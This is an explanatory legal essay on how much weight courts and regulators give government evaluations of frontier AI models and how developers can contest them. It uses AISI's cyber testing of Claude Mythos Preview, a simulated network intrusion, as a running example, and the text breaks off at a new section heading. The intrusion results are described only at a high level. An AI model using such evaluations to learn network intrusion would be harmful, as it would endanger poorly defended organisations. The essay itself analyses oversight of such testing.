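# Presumptions of Validity for Government AI Evaluation Findings and Developers' Rights to Contest Them

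## What a government evaluation finds and what a presumption adds

Several governments now test the most capable AI models, known in the industry as frontier models, for dangerous abilities such as breaking into computer networks or helping someone build a weapon. A public evaluator gives the model a set of tasks, studies how it performs and draws a conclusion, called an evaluation finding. The finding is adverse if the evaluator decides that the model crosses a danger threshold or breaks a rule, and favourable if the evaluator decides that it does neither. Once a licence, a fine or a release date depends on a finding, the law has to settle how far a regulator or judge must accept it as correct and what the developer must do to dispute it. Lawmakers often do this through a presumption, a rule that requires a decision-maker to accept one fact when another is proved.

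### One finding, four layers

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Claude Mythos Preview, a model that the US company Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026. One test was a simulated corporate network called The Last Ones, in which an attacker has to complete 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to control of the whole network. AISI estimates that this would take a human 20 hours. Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish. According to *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, it did so in 3 of its 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average.

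An evaluation finding can be divided into four layers, and people who agree on one may still dispute the next. The bottom layer is the raw result, in this case three completions in ten runs, with a budget of 100 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes).

AISI goes beyond the logs when it infers that the model can attack "small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems" without human help, once someone has given it network access. The simulated network had no active defenders or defensive software, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms, so AISI adds that it cannot say whether the model could break into a well-defended system.

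The next step would be to judge whether a model with this ability is too dangerous to release. Besides the test result, that judgment requires knowing who will get access, how well the safeguards hold, how many real companies are as poorly defended as the simulated one, and how much defenders would gain from the same tool. AISI advised organisations to install security updates, control access and keep proper logs, but did not rule on release.

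The last layer is the legal consequence, which is what an official may or must do because of the finding. AISI's finding has none, but under a different statute the same three completions could trigger a ban.

A legislature can attach a presumption to any of these layers, but the case for one weakens with each layer above the raw result. The evaluator watched the runs and holds the logs. If the raw result is wrong, the cause is probably an identifiable fault, such as a miscounted run or a broken scoring script, and a developer who sees the logs can point to it. Presuming the result is correct until someone finds such a fault avoids much pointless argument.

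The inference about capability is shakier, as AISI's own tests show. Mythos Preview failed a second simulation, Cooling Tower, which includes the kind of control equipment that runs industrial plants. AISI declined to conclude that the model was bad at attacking such equipment, because it had got stuck in the ordinary office-computing part. About five weeks after the launch, AISI reported on a newer checkpoint (a later saved version of the model). Shah (2026), in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*, quotes the results as 6 completions in 10 attempts on The Last Ones and 3 in 10 on Cooling Tower. The later success does not prove that the earlier version had the ability, but it does mean that a legal rule should tie any presumption to a named version. It also means that a model's failure on a test is weak evidence that it lacks the capability, which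 matters a lot for favourable findings.

The version tested may also differ from the one on sale. When the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) announced new testing agreements in May 2026, it noted that developers frequently supply models with reduced or removed safeguards. Testing such a model is a sensible way to measure its underlying ability, but the result shows much less about what a customer could do with the finished product.

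There is a reasonable argument for presuming that an evaluator's inference about capability is valid anyway. The developer has the model, the engineers and the computing power, so it can often produce contrary evidence more easily than the state can produce more of its own, and wrongly delaying a model may do less harm than wrongly releasing one. These reasons do not easily extend to the judgment of risk. How much danger the public should tolerate for a given benefit is a policy question, and skill at running cyber tests gives an evaluator no special authority to answer it.

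### How a presumption works

Under a presumption, once one side proves a basic fact, the decision-maker must accept a second, presumed fact unless the other side rebuts it. In the textbook example, if I prove that I posted a correctly addressed letter, the court must accept that it reached you until you bring evidence that it did not. A presumption differs in this way from an ordinary inference, which a judge may choose not to draw.

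For an AI evaluation, the basic fact might be that a public evaluator, following its published protocol, recorded that a model finished The Last Ones. The presumed fact might be that the model can attack a weakly defended network on its own. A developer can deny the basic fact, for instance by showing that the evaluator departed from the protocol, in which case the presumption never takes effect. Or it can concede that the runs took place as recorded but argue that the model lacks the ability.

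The difficulty of the second route depends on which burden the presumption shifts. A party with the burden of production must offer some evidence on a point or lose on it. A party with the burden of persuasion must convince the decision-maker to the required standard, and loses if the evidence is evenly balanced. Some statutes instead call a finding "prima facie evidence", meaning evidence that is enough to establish a point if no one offers evidence against it. Courts have sometimes disagreed about whether that phrase requires a conclusion or only permits one, so drafters should specify which they mean.

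Suppose a statute lets a regulator restrict any model that can attack a weakly defended network on its own, and the regulator has proved the basic fact. The developer's expert testifies that somebody had left an administrator's password in a file on the simulated network, which let the model skip the hard steps, and that the model never finished the attack once the password was gone.

The weakest kind of presumption disappears once the developer produces enough evidence for a reasonable person to doubt the presumed fact. Rule 301 of the US Federal Rules of Evidence, which governs federal civil cases unless a statute or another rule provides otherwise, is usually read this way (lawyers call this the "bursting bubble"). The rule puts the burden of production on the party that the presumption works against, but does not shift the burden of persuasion. Once the presumption is gone, the evaluator's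 report remains in evidence and may still persuade the tribunal, but the tribunal is no longer required to accept the presumed fact.

A stronger presumption also shifts the burden of persuasion, so the developer must show that the model more likely than not lacks the ability. An even stronger presumption can be rebutted only by clear and convincing evidence, the standard a challenger must meet to invalidate a granted patent in US courts. Courts do not assign this standard a percentage, but it is much higher than "more likely than not".

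| What the tribunal makes of the evidence | Presumption disappears on contrary evidence | Presumption shifts persuasion | Presumption needs clear and convincing proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer brings nothing | Regulator wins | Regulator wins | Regulator wins |
| Evenly balanced | Developer wins | Regulator wins | Regulator wins |
| 60% likely that the model lacks the ability | Developer wins | Developer wins | Regulator wins |
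| 95% likely that the model lacks the ability | Developer wins | Developer wins | Developer wins |

The strength of the presumption changes the outcome only in the two middle rows, but disputes over frontier models will probably often fall in those rows. Ten runs are a small sample, and experts can argue at length about whether a leftover password spoiled a test or made it realistic.

A conclusive presumption would decide every row for the regulator, because no evidence may rebut it. It is a substantive rule worded as a rule of evidence. If the law conclusively presumes that a model that finishes The Last Ones is dangerous, it restricts models that finish The Last Ones whether or not they are dangerous. A legislature may have good reasons to want such a bright-line rule, but it should then defend the rule openly as policy.

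Several presumptions about official acts have similar names but different effects. The presumption of regularity is the assumption that officials followed proper procedure and acted for proper reasons, so it mostly protects the raw result. The presumption of correctness is the assumption that what the official found is factually right. The presumption of validity concerns legal effect. If a regulator bans a model, the ban binds the developer until a competent body sets it aside, even if the finding behind it is mistaken. (In US patent law, the phrase means only that a granted patent is presumed valid until someone proves otherwise.) Under the presumption of conformity, a product that meets a recognised standard or passes a recognised assessment is treated as complying with the law, which usually helps the developer.

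Deference differs from presumption, though people often confuse the two. A presumption governs what the factfinder is to accept and who has to prove what. Deference is a court's restraint in replacing an official's judgment with its own, and it normally applies after the official has decided. A statute can provide one without the other. A regulator might carry the full burden of persuasion at the hearing, win narrowly, and then face an appeal in which the court asks only whether the decision was reasonable. Another statute might presume the finding correct at the hearing but let the court decide everything afresh. A drafter who gives the regulator both advantages should do so knowingly, because the developer is then at a disadvantage both at the hearing and on appeal.

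### Who issues findings now

Of the three best-known public evaluators, two have no power to make anyone act on what they find.

AISI tests models before release under voluntary agreements with developers, but its access is not guaranteed. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* recounts reports that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the British testers until a US review was complete. In October 2026 the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said that AISI was evaluating the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The government has since promised AISI another £120 million, as The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reports, but it has not given AISI legal authority to match. In ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*, Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute,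 a research organisation, complains that the government's October plans contained "no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers".

CAISI, the US body, is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in the Commerce Department. According to the Commerce Department, President Trump ordered the executive branch on 29 September 2026 to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". NIST now describes CAISI under its new name in *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. The body still makes voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified evaluations of risks such as cyberattack and biological or chemical weapons.

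Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* notes that nobody in the federal government or at the AI companies has a legal duty to listen to CAISI, and no statute codifies its responsibilities. The article gives the example of the Commerce Department's export controls on two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable. CAISI had apparently tested the model in question days earlier, yet its evaluations seem to have had little influence on the decision. A developer can therefore suffer a severe legal consequence that does not visibly rest on any finding, and a presumption about findings would not help either side in that dispute.

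CAISI's independence is also in question. In June 2026 officials including the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, told CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments while agencies carried out a new executive order, according to unnamed sources in Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. NIST (2026) still released CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), on a Chinese model and dated 8 July, on 17 July. But in November ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, reported that CAISI had stopped publishing its research and had no permanent head. Two unnamed former officials said its staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office.

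Anonymous accounts call for some caution, and closeness to the White House could also bring CAISI money and attention, as some of its supporters hope. But the presumption of regularity depends on confidence that officials act for proper reasons. That confidence is hard to justify if critics are right to fear that political pressure will alter or suppress findings, and outsiders cannot check unpublished findings.

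*Article 92* of the EU's AI Act allows the European Commission's AI Office to evaluate a general-purpose model when the information it has requested is not enough to judge whether the provider complies, or when it is investigating systemic risks at EU level. The Commission may appoint independent experts and request access to the model, including its source code. A provider that refuses access can be fined. These enforcement powers have applied since 2 August 2026 and include requiring a provider to restrict or withdraw a model. An adverse finding from the AI Office can therefore lead to all four layers within one institution, which is a good reason to distinguish the layers when reading such a finding.

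### The US executive order of June 2026

The order that reportedly silenced CAISI also created a second way for the US government to make findings about AI models. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Executive Order 14409, 2 June 2026) gave agencies 60 days to build a classified process for measuring the cyber abilities of AI models and to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The Director of the National Security Agency decides whether a model meets that threshold after consulting other officials. The agencies share their assessments with developers "as appropriate", so a developer isn't guaranteed to see the assessment of its own model.

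The order also called for a voluntary framework under which a developer can ask the government whether a model under development meets the definition. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before the model's planned release to other "trusted partners". The developer can work with officials to choose these partners, who receive the model before the public so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure. An earlier draft allowed up to 90 days and some industry officials wanted 14, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR.

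Designation has almost no legal effect. The order's section on frontier models does not authorise a mandatory licence or pre-approval for releasing a model. The order also creates no right enforceable against the government, so a developer who thinks the National Security Agency misjudged its model would have to find a right to challenge the designation in some other law. A company may still hesitate to release a model that security officials have told it is dangerous.

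*US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported on 4 August that the White House had completed the framework. Five weeks later, the White House had still not published the text, according to *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (CBS News, 2026). Outsiders therefore cannot easily tell whether the framework gives developers any way to dispute a designation.

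Neither the executive order nor Article 92 expressly presumes that an evaluation finding is correct, and AISI and CAISI work through agreements that do not bind anyone else to accept their conclusions. A state or foreign statute may contain such a presumption, but it would not govern these bodies. Congress had not settled the matter by the start of December 2026 either. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes one of the main bills, the FRONTIER Act, as still under revision. For now, a regulator defending a finding in court, or a developer contesting it, has to argue from the general law on official findings.

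## How much weight the law already gives official findings

The general law gives official findings weight through presumptions of regularity, correctness and validity. In addition, a finding that an agency made for its own purposes can be used years later as evidence in a lawsuit between other parties. No legislature designed these rules for AI models, so a drafter who borrows one needs to know when it applies and what defeats it.

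### Regularity

The leading US authority on the presumption of regularity is the Supreme Court's 1926 decision in *United States v. Chemical Foundation*. During the First World War, the government seized German-owned patents, and a State Department official acting for the President authorised their private sale to the Chemical Foundation, a company created to hold them for American industry. The Coolidge administration later sued to undo the sale, claiming that misrepresentations had induced the official to approve it. The Court upheld the sale, holding that courts presume officials "have properly discharged their official duties" unless there is "clear evidence to the contrary". As Just Security's *The “Presumption of Regularity” in Trump Administration Litigation* (2025) points out, the presumption worked against the government here, because the government was the party alleging that the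 process had gone wrong.

Some of the Court's language goes beyond procedure. According to the official summary of the case, courts will not review the reasons given for the orders "or the basis of fact on which they rest". Read literally, that would also prevent courts from reviewing whether a finding is true. But two lower courts had already heard the evidence of misrepresentation and rejected it, and the Supreme Court declined to reopen the point. The case is therefore weak authority for shielding facts that no court has examined.

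The presumption matters most when the challenger offers no evidence. In *United States v. Neelly*, the officer who had conducted a disputed hearing and the reporter who had transcribed it were both available to testify, but the challenger's lawyer declined to raise the issue, and the court relied on the presumption. *Louis Stern Sons, Inc. v. United States*, a customs case, is closer to AI testing. An appraiser had valued imported goods from a sample, and the government offered no testimony that he had taken the sample properly. The court presumed that he had, because the importer had not tried to show otherwise.

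An AI evaluator could ask for the same treatment. It shouldn't need testimony from the engineer who started each of ten test runs unless the developer can point to something that went wrong. But a developer who hasn't seen the logs has little to point to, while an importer at least knows its own goods and can often have them examined again.

The threshold for rebuttal can be something other than "clear evidence." The Code of Federal Regulations' *Regularity of government affairs* (1985), which applies when the Navy reviews the discharges of former sailors and marines, lets "substantial credible evidence" rebut the presumption. A legislature writing an AI statute can choose its own wording, and probably should, because "clear evidence" leaves room to argue about whether the developer must meet the same demanding standard as someone challenging a patent.

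Citizens to Preserve Overton Park v. Volpe (1971) limited the presumption of regularity. Congress had barred federal money for roads through public parks if a "feasible and prudent" alternative existed. The Secretary of Transportation approved a six-lane motorway through a park in Memphis without making formal findings. The Supreme Court accepted that the presumption applied to his decision but held that it did not protect the decision from "thorough, probing, in-depth review". It sent the case back so that the trial court could examine the full record the Secretary had before him, instead of the affidavits his department had written for the litigation.

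The Court also said that where an agency made formal findings at the time of its decision, a challenger must make a strong showing of bad faith or improper behaviour before a court will ask officials how they decided. Where the agency made no such findings, questioning officials may be the only way to review the decision. The presumption therefore gives real protection to an evaluator that records its protocol and reasoning as it goes, while an evaluator that issues only a conclusion may see its staff called to testify.

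#### Judges who declined to presume regularity

Since January 2025, US judges have withheld the presumption unusually often. Just Security, an online law journal, keeps a running study of court rulings against the second Trump administration. In September 2025 it listed 16 cases in which courts were concerned that the government had not complied with their orders, over 35 in which they distrusted the government's information, and 52 in which they found its actions arbitrary. By November the figures were 26, over 60 and 68. The number of cases involving distrusted information had reached 90 by March 2026, according to Just Security's *What the Presumption of Regularity’s Erosion Means for Challenges to Executive Action*. The news organisation ProPublica reviewed hundreds of cases in which judges had criticised government lawyers and counted only those that referred to the presumption by name.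 By July 2026 it had found more than 40.

These numbers can't be turned into a failure rate, because both counts started from cases in which judges had complained. *Milestone Crossed* (Goodman, 2026) put the total number of lawsuits filed against the administration's policies at 1,000 by November. Higher courts have also reversed some of the rulings. Magistrate Judge Zia Faruqui, one of the most quoted sceptics, was overruled by his district's chief judge. The Justice Department told ProPublica that it stands behind "the professionalism and good faith of its attorneys". About half of ProPublica's cases came from districts such as Washington, Maryland and Virginia, where Democratic appointees often hear challenges to the administration, but the critics also include appointees of Donald Trump and George W. Bush.

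Two of the rulings matter for a technical agency because neither depended on finding a corrupt motive. In Washington state, Judge Lauren King held that numerous factual errors and conflicting statements in the government's filings had overcome the presumption. In New Jersey, Judge Christine O'Hearn said she would no longer accept the government's factual statements "unless they are made under oath by an individual with personal knowledge". An AI evaluator could meet that demand fairly easily by having the person who ran the tests swear that the logs are accurate, and a careful evaluator would do this before a court required it.

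The Supreme Court came close to the issue in *Trump v. Cook* (2026). President Trump had tried to remove Lisa Cook, a governor of the Federal Reserve, over alleged mortgage fraud. His Solicitor General asked the Court to presume the decision was regular. The Court ruled against Trump by five votes to four, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026). Chief Justice Roberts wrote that review was deferential, but that judges need not show "a naiveté from which ordinary citizens are free". Justice Thomas dissented, relying on *Chemical Foundation*'s language about reasons and facts.

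Just Security's *U.S. Supreme Court’s Rejection of the “Presumption of Regularity”* may overstate the decision by treating it as a victory for the sceptical lower courts, because the case turned on a statute that requires "cause" for removal and on the Federal Reserve's unusual independence. A second Just Security article, published a day later, notes that the Court has not ruled explicitly on the presumption since January 2025 and has consistently granted the administration interim relief. A regulator can still invoke Chemical Foundation but can't count on it to settle a dispute.

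A dispute over a Washington golf course shows how a safety finding can fail. The government wanted to close the East Potomac course and cited a deteriorating seawall as a danger to "life and limb". Judge Ana Reyes noted that officials had known about the wall since 2011, and President Trump had been posting about his plans to redesign the course. Naham's *Golf course judge snaps as DOJ lawyer invokes 'presumption of regularity'* reports that she was unmoved when a government lawyer claimed that presumption. She had already issued a preliminary injunction. Her opinion listed at least six government statements that contradicted the public record, according to Litman's *The Impossible Plight of a DOJ Lawyer in the Trump Administration*.

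A developer could make a similar argument if a senior official had announced, before testing began, that its model would never reach the market. That would be good evidence that the restriction was a pretext. It would be much weaker evidence that the testers had miscounted, because test results can be accurate even if the government wants to restrict the model for another reason. A court should therefore be able to withdraw the presumption from the decision to restrict without automatically throwing out the test results.

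### Correctness

US tax law has the best-known presumption of correctness. When the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) determines that someone owes more tax, the taxpayer normally has to prove the determination wrong.

In Helvering v. Taylor (1935), a taxpayer proved that the government's calculation of his gain on some shares was arbitrary and excessive, but he could not prove the right figure. The Board of Tax Appeals ruled against him for that reason. The Supreme Court held that a taxpayer who has shown a determination to be arbitrary doesn't have to pay simply because he can't supply a correct one, and that the case had to go back for a new hearing.

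The same distinction would matter a great deal to a developer. Under the approach in Taylor, a developer that proved a leftover password had made a test unsound would not also have to prove what its model can do. The finding would no longer have a basis, and the evaluator would have to test again.

In United States v. Janis (1976), Los Angeles police had seized a bookmaker's records under a defective warrant and given them to the IRS. The IRS calculated his average daily bets from five days of records, multiplied that by 77 days, and sent him an assessment of about $89,000. The Supreme Court observed that if the records were excluded, the assessment would be "naked", without any foundation, and the taxpayer might not bear the usual burden of proving it wrong. The Court allowed the records as evidence, so this point did not decide the case, but lower courts have built on it. In Weimerskirch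 v. Commissioner (1979), a federal appeals court refused to presume an assessment correct because the IRS alleged income from selling heroin but had produced no evidence linking the taxpayer to any sales.

The tax cases suggest that, at a minimum, an evaluator must put some foundation for an AI finding in evidence before the developer has to answer it. A finding with its classified material removed could easily be "naked" in the Janis sense, meaning without any foundation. Janis also shows that extrapolation is allowed. Going from five days to 77 is a large step, as is going from ten runs on a simulated network to a statement about real companies.

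One justification for the tax rule applies poorly to AI evaluations, though. It makes sense to ask taxpayers for proof because they hold the receipts, but after an evaluation, the developer holds the model and the evaluator holds the record of the test. Congress has also softened the tax rule since these cases. Under section 7491 of the Internal Revenue Code, the burden on a factual issue moves to the government if the taxpayer brings credible evidence, has kept proper records and has cooperated. Companies with a net worth above $7 million do not qualify, so an AI statute that copied the provision unchanged would exclude every frontier developer.

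Patent law provides a stronger presumption. In Microsoft v. i4i (2011), the Supreme Court confirmed that a challenger must prove a patent invalid by clear and convincing evidence. i4i, a small software company, had sued Microsoft over a document-editing feature in Word. Microsoft argued that the patent was invalid because i4i had sold an earlier program containing the invention more than a year before applying for the patent. The Patent Office had never seen that program, and the program's source code no longer existed.

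Microsoft argued that the standard of proof should drop for evidence that the Patent Office had not considered. The Court refused to lower it, but accepted that if the office lacked important facts, its judgment "may lose significant force" and the challenger may find the standard easier to meet. A judge can tell the jury to take this into account. Justice Breyer wrote in a concurrence that the high standard applies to disputed facts and not to questions of law. The same distinction would separate a model's test results from the legal question of whether they show a breach of a statute.

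A statute could apply the i4i rule to AI findings, but it should let a judge discount new evidence that the developer could easily have shared earlier. A company challenging a patent has usually had no part in the examination, so nobody can blame it for evidence that the examiner missed. A developer, however, often works with the evaluator for weeks, and it might hold back its best experiment for court if new evidence automatically carried more weight.

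Patent law also shows that a strong presumption need not apply everywhere. A challenger who goes back to the Patent Office's own review board, instead of to a court, has to meet only the ordinary standard, a preponderance of the evidence, by showing that the patent is more likely than not invalid. A lay jury needs considerably stronger evidence to override the experts than the experts need to correct themselves.

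### Legal effect until someone sets the decision aside

In the early 1970s, Britain's Monopolies Commission reported that Hoffmann-La Roche was charging far too much for the tranquillisers Librium and Valium, and the government ordered the company to cut its prices. The company argued that the order was void because the Commission had treated it unfairly, and that it could therefore return to its old prices. In Hoffmann-La Roche v. Secretary of State for Trade and Industry (1975), the House of Lords made the company obey the order while its challenge was pending. Lord Diplock explained that courts presume such an order valid until the challenger persuades them otherwise. If the challenger succeeds, the law treats the order as never having had any effect.

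The presumption of validity is meant to stop people from deciding for themselves which official acts bind them, but it has exceptions. In Boddington v. British Transport Police (1999), the House of Lords held that a criminal defendant may argue that the rule he is accused of breaking is invalid. A developer prosecuted in England for releasing a banned model could probably do the same unless the statute ruled it out.

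Under EU law, too, acts of the EU institutions are presumed lawful and have legal effect until a court annuls them or the institution withdraws them. The Court of Justice applied this rule in Commission v. BASF (C-137/92 P, 1994). In 1988 the European Commission had fined a group of chemical companies for running a cartel in PVC, a plastic. It then emerged that staff had altered the decision's text after the commissioners adopted it, and that nobody had properly authenticated the final version. A lower court declared the decision "non-existent". The Court of Justice disagreed, holding that an act is non-existent only if its defect is so grave and obvious that the legal order cannot tolerate it. But it annulled the decision for the missing authentication, without deciding whether there had been a cartel. Six weeks later the Commission adopted a new decision against the companies.

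Under the French *privilège du préalable*, an administrative decision binds at once, and a lawsuit against it does not normally suspend it. Under section 43 of the German Administrative Procedure Act, an administrative act remains effective until it is withdrawn or annulled, or until it lapses. Section 44 makes an act void if it has an especially serious and obvious defect. In Germany, unlike in France, an objection or lawsuit usually suspends the act.

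None of this establishes that an official was right about the facts, and German law is especially clear about this. Other courts and agencies must accept that an act exists and what it orders (*Tatbestandswirkung*). The factual findings behind it bind them only if a statute separately provides for this (*Feststellungswirkung*). Suppose a German regulator bans a model after finding that it can break into well-defended networks, and one of the developer's customers then sues over a break-in. The court must accept that selling the model is illegal, but both sides may still bring evidence on whether the model can break into such networks.

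The presumption of validity also requires an official act with legal consequences, so it does not apply to voluntary evaluations by AISI and CAISI.

### Weight in later lawsuits

A finding without legal effect can still seriously weaken a developer's case in court. US courts normally exclude hearsay, meaning statements made outside the courtroom that a party offers as proof of what they assert. Rule 803(8) of the Federal Rules of Evidence makes an exception for public records. In civil cases, the exception covers factual findings from a legally authorised investigation, unless the opponent shows that the source or the circumstances make them untrustworthy.

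The Supreme Court read the exception broadly in Beech Aircraft v. Rainey (1988). A Navy training aircraft had crashed, killing the instructor and her student. Their families sued the manufacturer, claiming that the engine had lost power. The Navy's investigator had written that it was almost impossible to say exactly what had happened, but that pilot error was the most probable cause. The Court held that the exception covers conclusions and opinions, as long as they rest on a factual investigation and are trustworthy. It did not decide whether the exception also covers conclusions of law. The families still got a new trial, because the trial judge had wrongly kept out part of one husband's account of the accident.

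The Court pointed to four factors that the drafters of the rule had suggested for judging trustworthiness: how promptly the investigation took place, how skilled the investigator was, whether there was a hearing, and whether the investigator had a motive to reach a particular answer. An AISI or CAISI report on a frontier model would do well on promptness and skill. But neither body holds hearings, and the White House's reported instruction to CAISI to stop publishing its assessments would give an opponent grounds to question CAISI's motive. A developer could use that argument against an adverse finding, and an injured person could use it against a favourable finding that the developer relied on in its defence.

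Admission under Rule 803(8) does not create a presumption. The jury may reject the report, and the opponent can call its own experts. In practice, jurors may still give an official report more weight than the testimony of a party's paid expert.

Antitrust law goes further. Under section 5(a) of the US Clayton Act, if the federal government wins a final judgment that a company broke the antitrust laws, private plaintiffs can use the judgment as prima facie evidence of the violation. This rule doesn't apply to settlements that a court approves before hearing any testimony, which gives companies a good reason to settle early. Congress gave less weight to agency findings than to court judgments, and the same section bars courts from treating the Federal Trade Commission's antitrust findings as conclusive in private antitrust suits.

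The EU chose differently in Article 9 of the 2014 Damages Directive, which covers competition cases. Once a national competition authority's decision that a company broke the rules is final, courts in the same country must treat the infringement as irrefutably established when victims sue. In other member states, the decision counts as at least prima facie evidence. A separate regulation forbids national courts to contradict the Commission's competition decisions, and the Otis case, which concerned a lift cartel, examined whether that rule is compatible with the right to a fair trial. Victims still have to prove their losses. A decision becomes final under Article 9 only after the company has used up its appeals or let the deadline pass, so a court has examined the finding or at least had the chance to.

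Article 10 of the EU's new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) matters most for AI, because the directive treats software as a product. An injured person normally has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused them damage. But if they show that the product breached a mandatory safety requirement meant to protect against the kind of damage they suffered, the court must presume that the product was defective. If the damage is of a kind typically consistent with that defect, the court must also presume causation. The defendant may rebut both presumptions.

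Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. It applies only to products placed on the market after that date, and earlier products stay under the 1985 rules. A claimant has to check the national statute and the model's release date before relying on Article 10. If a country misses the deadline, its courts should interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as they can, but an EU directive alone does not impose duties on a private company.

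### How one finding could decide a damages case

Suppose a criminal uses a frontier model released in 2027 to shut down a hospital's computers, and a patient is injured because her treatment stops. A year before the attack, the EU's AI Office had tested the model, and the Commission had decided that the developer had failed to reduce the risk of cyberattacks as the AI Act requires. The Commission imposed a small fine, which the developer paid without appealing.

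The patient sues under a national law that implements Article 10. She has no access to the model and couldn't afford to test it if she did, so she submits the Commission's decision as evidence. If the court accepts that the decision proves a breach, and that the duty was a safety requirement meant to protect people like her, it must presume that the model was defective. Injury after a cyberattack is arguably typical of a model with weak safeguards against such attacks, so the court may then presume causation as well. The criminal's part in the attack does not reduce the developer's liability to her. Unless the developer can rebut one of the presumptions, she has established most of her case with a single finding.

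Her case could fail for several reasons. The developer would argue that the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models are rules for managing risk across society, not product safety requirements meant to protect individual patients. No court had settled that question by the start of December 2026. The developer would also argue that the criminal could have used another model. Nothing in the directive makes the Commission's finding binding in the way that Article 9 does for competition decisions.

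The presumption of validity could fill part of that gap. The Court of Justice held in Foto-Frost (1987) that national courts cannot declare an act of an EU institution invalid. In TWD Textilwerke Deggendorf (1994), it held that a party who plainly could have challenged a decision in time cannot contest its validity later in a national court. The developer had two months to challenge the decision and did not, because the fine was small. It can still argue that the decision does not prove a defect or causation, but it may be too late to deny the breach itself.

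In an American court, the patient would probably offer the evaluation report under Rule 803(8), without a presumption of defect. The developer could attack its trustworthiness and present its own tests. She might still win, but she would have to persuade the jury that the model was defective and that the defect caused her injury.

A precautionary finding may also fall short of the civil standard of proof. A regulator might sensibly restrict a model if it thinks there is a 30 percent chance that the model can carry out a serious attack, but a civil court awards damages only if the claimant's case is more likely than not to be true. If the court treats the regulator's finding as proof that the model had the ability, the developer pays damages for something the regulator thought probably untrue. An evaluator should therefore state how confident it is, and a statute should specify whether private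 claimants may rely on the finding and for what purpose. Otherwise, developers will have good reason to contest every adverse finding, however small the penalty.

### The reasons for such weight, and a new evaluator

The usual justifications for these rules are expertise, cost and finality. Courts also hold back to preserve their own authority. Lawfare, a website on law and national security, links the presumption of regularity to this kind of restraint, which the legal scholar Alexander Bickel called the "passive virtues". Harvard Gazette's *Voice of DOJ experience makes case for 'deference doctrine'* (2025) reports that Andrew Mergen, who spent three decades at the Justice Department, sees an urgent need to protect the presumption.

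Expertise is the strongest reason to listen to an AI evaluator, but it is a poor reason to presume that the evaluator is right. AISI has more experience testing frontier models than any judge will have. But it dates only from 2023, and the AI Office's enforcement powers are four months old, so nobody can yet say how often their findings survive a serious challenge. Even long experience doesn't guarantee accuracy. The US Patent Office had two centuries of practice when John Allison and Mark Lemley reported in 1998 that courts had struck down 46 percent of the 300 patents in their study, all of which had received a final ruling on validity. The office's overall error rate must be lower, because people tend to litigate doubtful patents. A new evaluator could begin to build a comparable record by publishing how its findings hold up when someone repeats the tests.

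The argument that presumptions save agencies work depends on how many findings they make. Tax authorities make huge numbers of determinations and could not function if they had to prove each one from scratch. A frontier AI evaluator might issue a few dozen findings a year, any of which could hold up a product worth billions. It already has the logs, so proving what happened in a test would take comparatively little work. The argument better supports presuming small procedural facts that no one has real reason to doubt, such as the accuracy of the server's clock.

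Kranz (2025) observes in *When Government Gets It Right* that courts ordinarily trust an agency's account of the process it followed, the record it relied on and its reasons. A new evaluator can earn trust in each separately. It can earn trust in its process and record fairly quickly by publishing its protocol before testing and preserving the complete logs. Trust in its reasons is harder to earn, especially if its staff answer informally to politicians.

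The case for finality doesn't depend on an agency's track record. If a regulator bans a model, the developer, its customers and its rivals all need to know at once whether they can use it, however new the agency is. That supports giving the ban legal effect until a court sets it aside, but not treating the findings behind it as settled, because a finding about a model's abilities can go out of date faster than a court can hear an appeal. AISI's results for Claude Mythos Preview, for example, changed within weeks.

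On these grounds, a new evaluator has a good claim to the presumption of validity from its first day if the statute gives it power to make binding decisions. It can claim the presumption of regularity as soon as it keeps proper records. The case for presuming its conclusions correct is much weaker, and it is weakest where a court would use them to award damages to a third party.

| Form of weight | Leading authority | What triggers it | What defeats it |
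|---|---|---|---|
| Presumption of regularity | Chemical Foundation; Overton Park | An official act within the official's duties | Clear evidence of irregularity; some judges have accepted repeated errors or contradictions |
| Presumption of correctness, tax | Helvering v. Taylor; Janis | An IRS determination with some foundation | Proof that it is arbitrary, without necessarily proving the right figure |
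| Presumption of correctness, patents | Microsoft v. i4i | The grant of a patent | Clear and convincing evidence in court; evidence the office never saw may weigh more |
| Presumption of validity | Hoffmann-La Roche; Commission v. BASF | An official act with legal effect | Annulment or withdrawal, or a defect so grave and obvious that the act is void from the start |
| Admission as evidence | Rule 803(8); Beech Aircraft v. Rainey | Factual findings from a legally authorised investigation, in a civil case | Proof of untrustworthiness keeps the report out; if it comes in, contrary evidence can outweigh it |
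| Prima facie evidence of an antitrust violation | Clayton Act, section 5(a) | A final judgment won by the US government, other than an early settlement | Contrary evidence |
| Irrefutable proof of a competition infringement | EU Damages Directive, Article 9 | A final decision of the same country's competition authority or review court | Nothing in the damages case; the company must appeal before the decision becomes final |
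| Presumption of a product defect | EU Product Liability Directive, Article 10 | Proof that the product breached a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of damage | Evidence that the product was not defective |

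## Testing a presumption against due process and fair-trial rights

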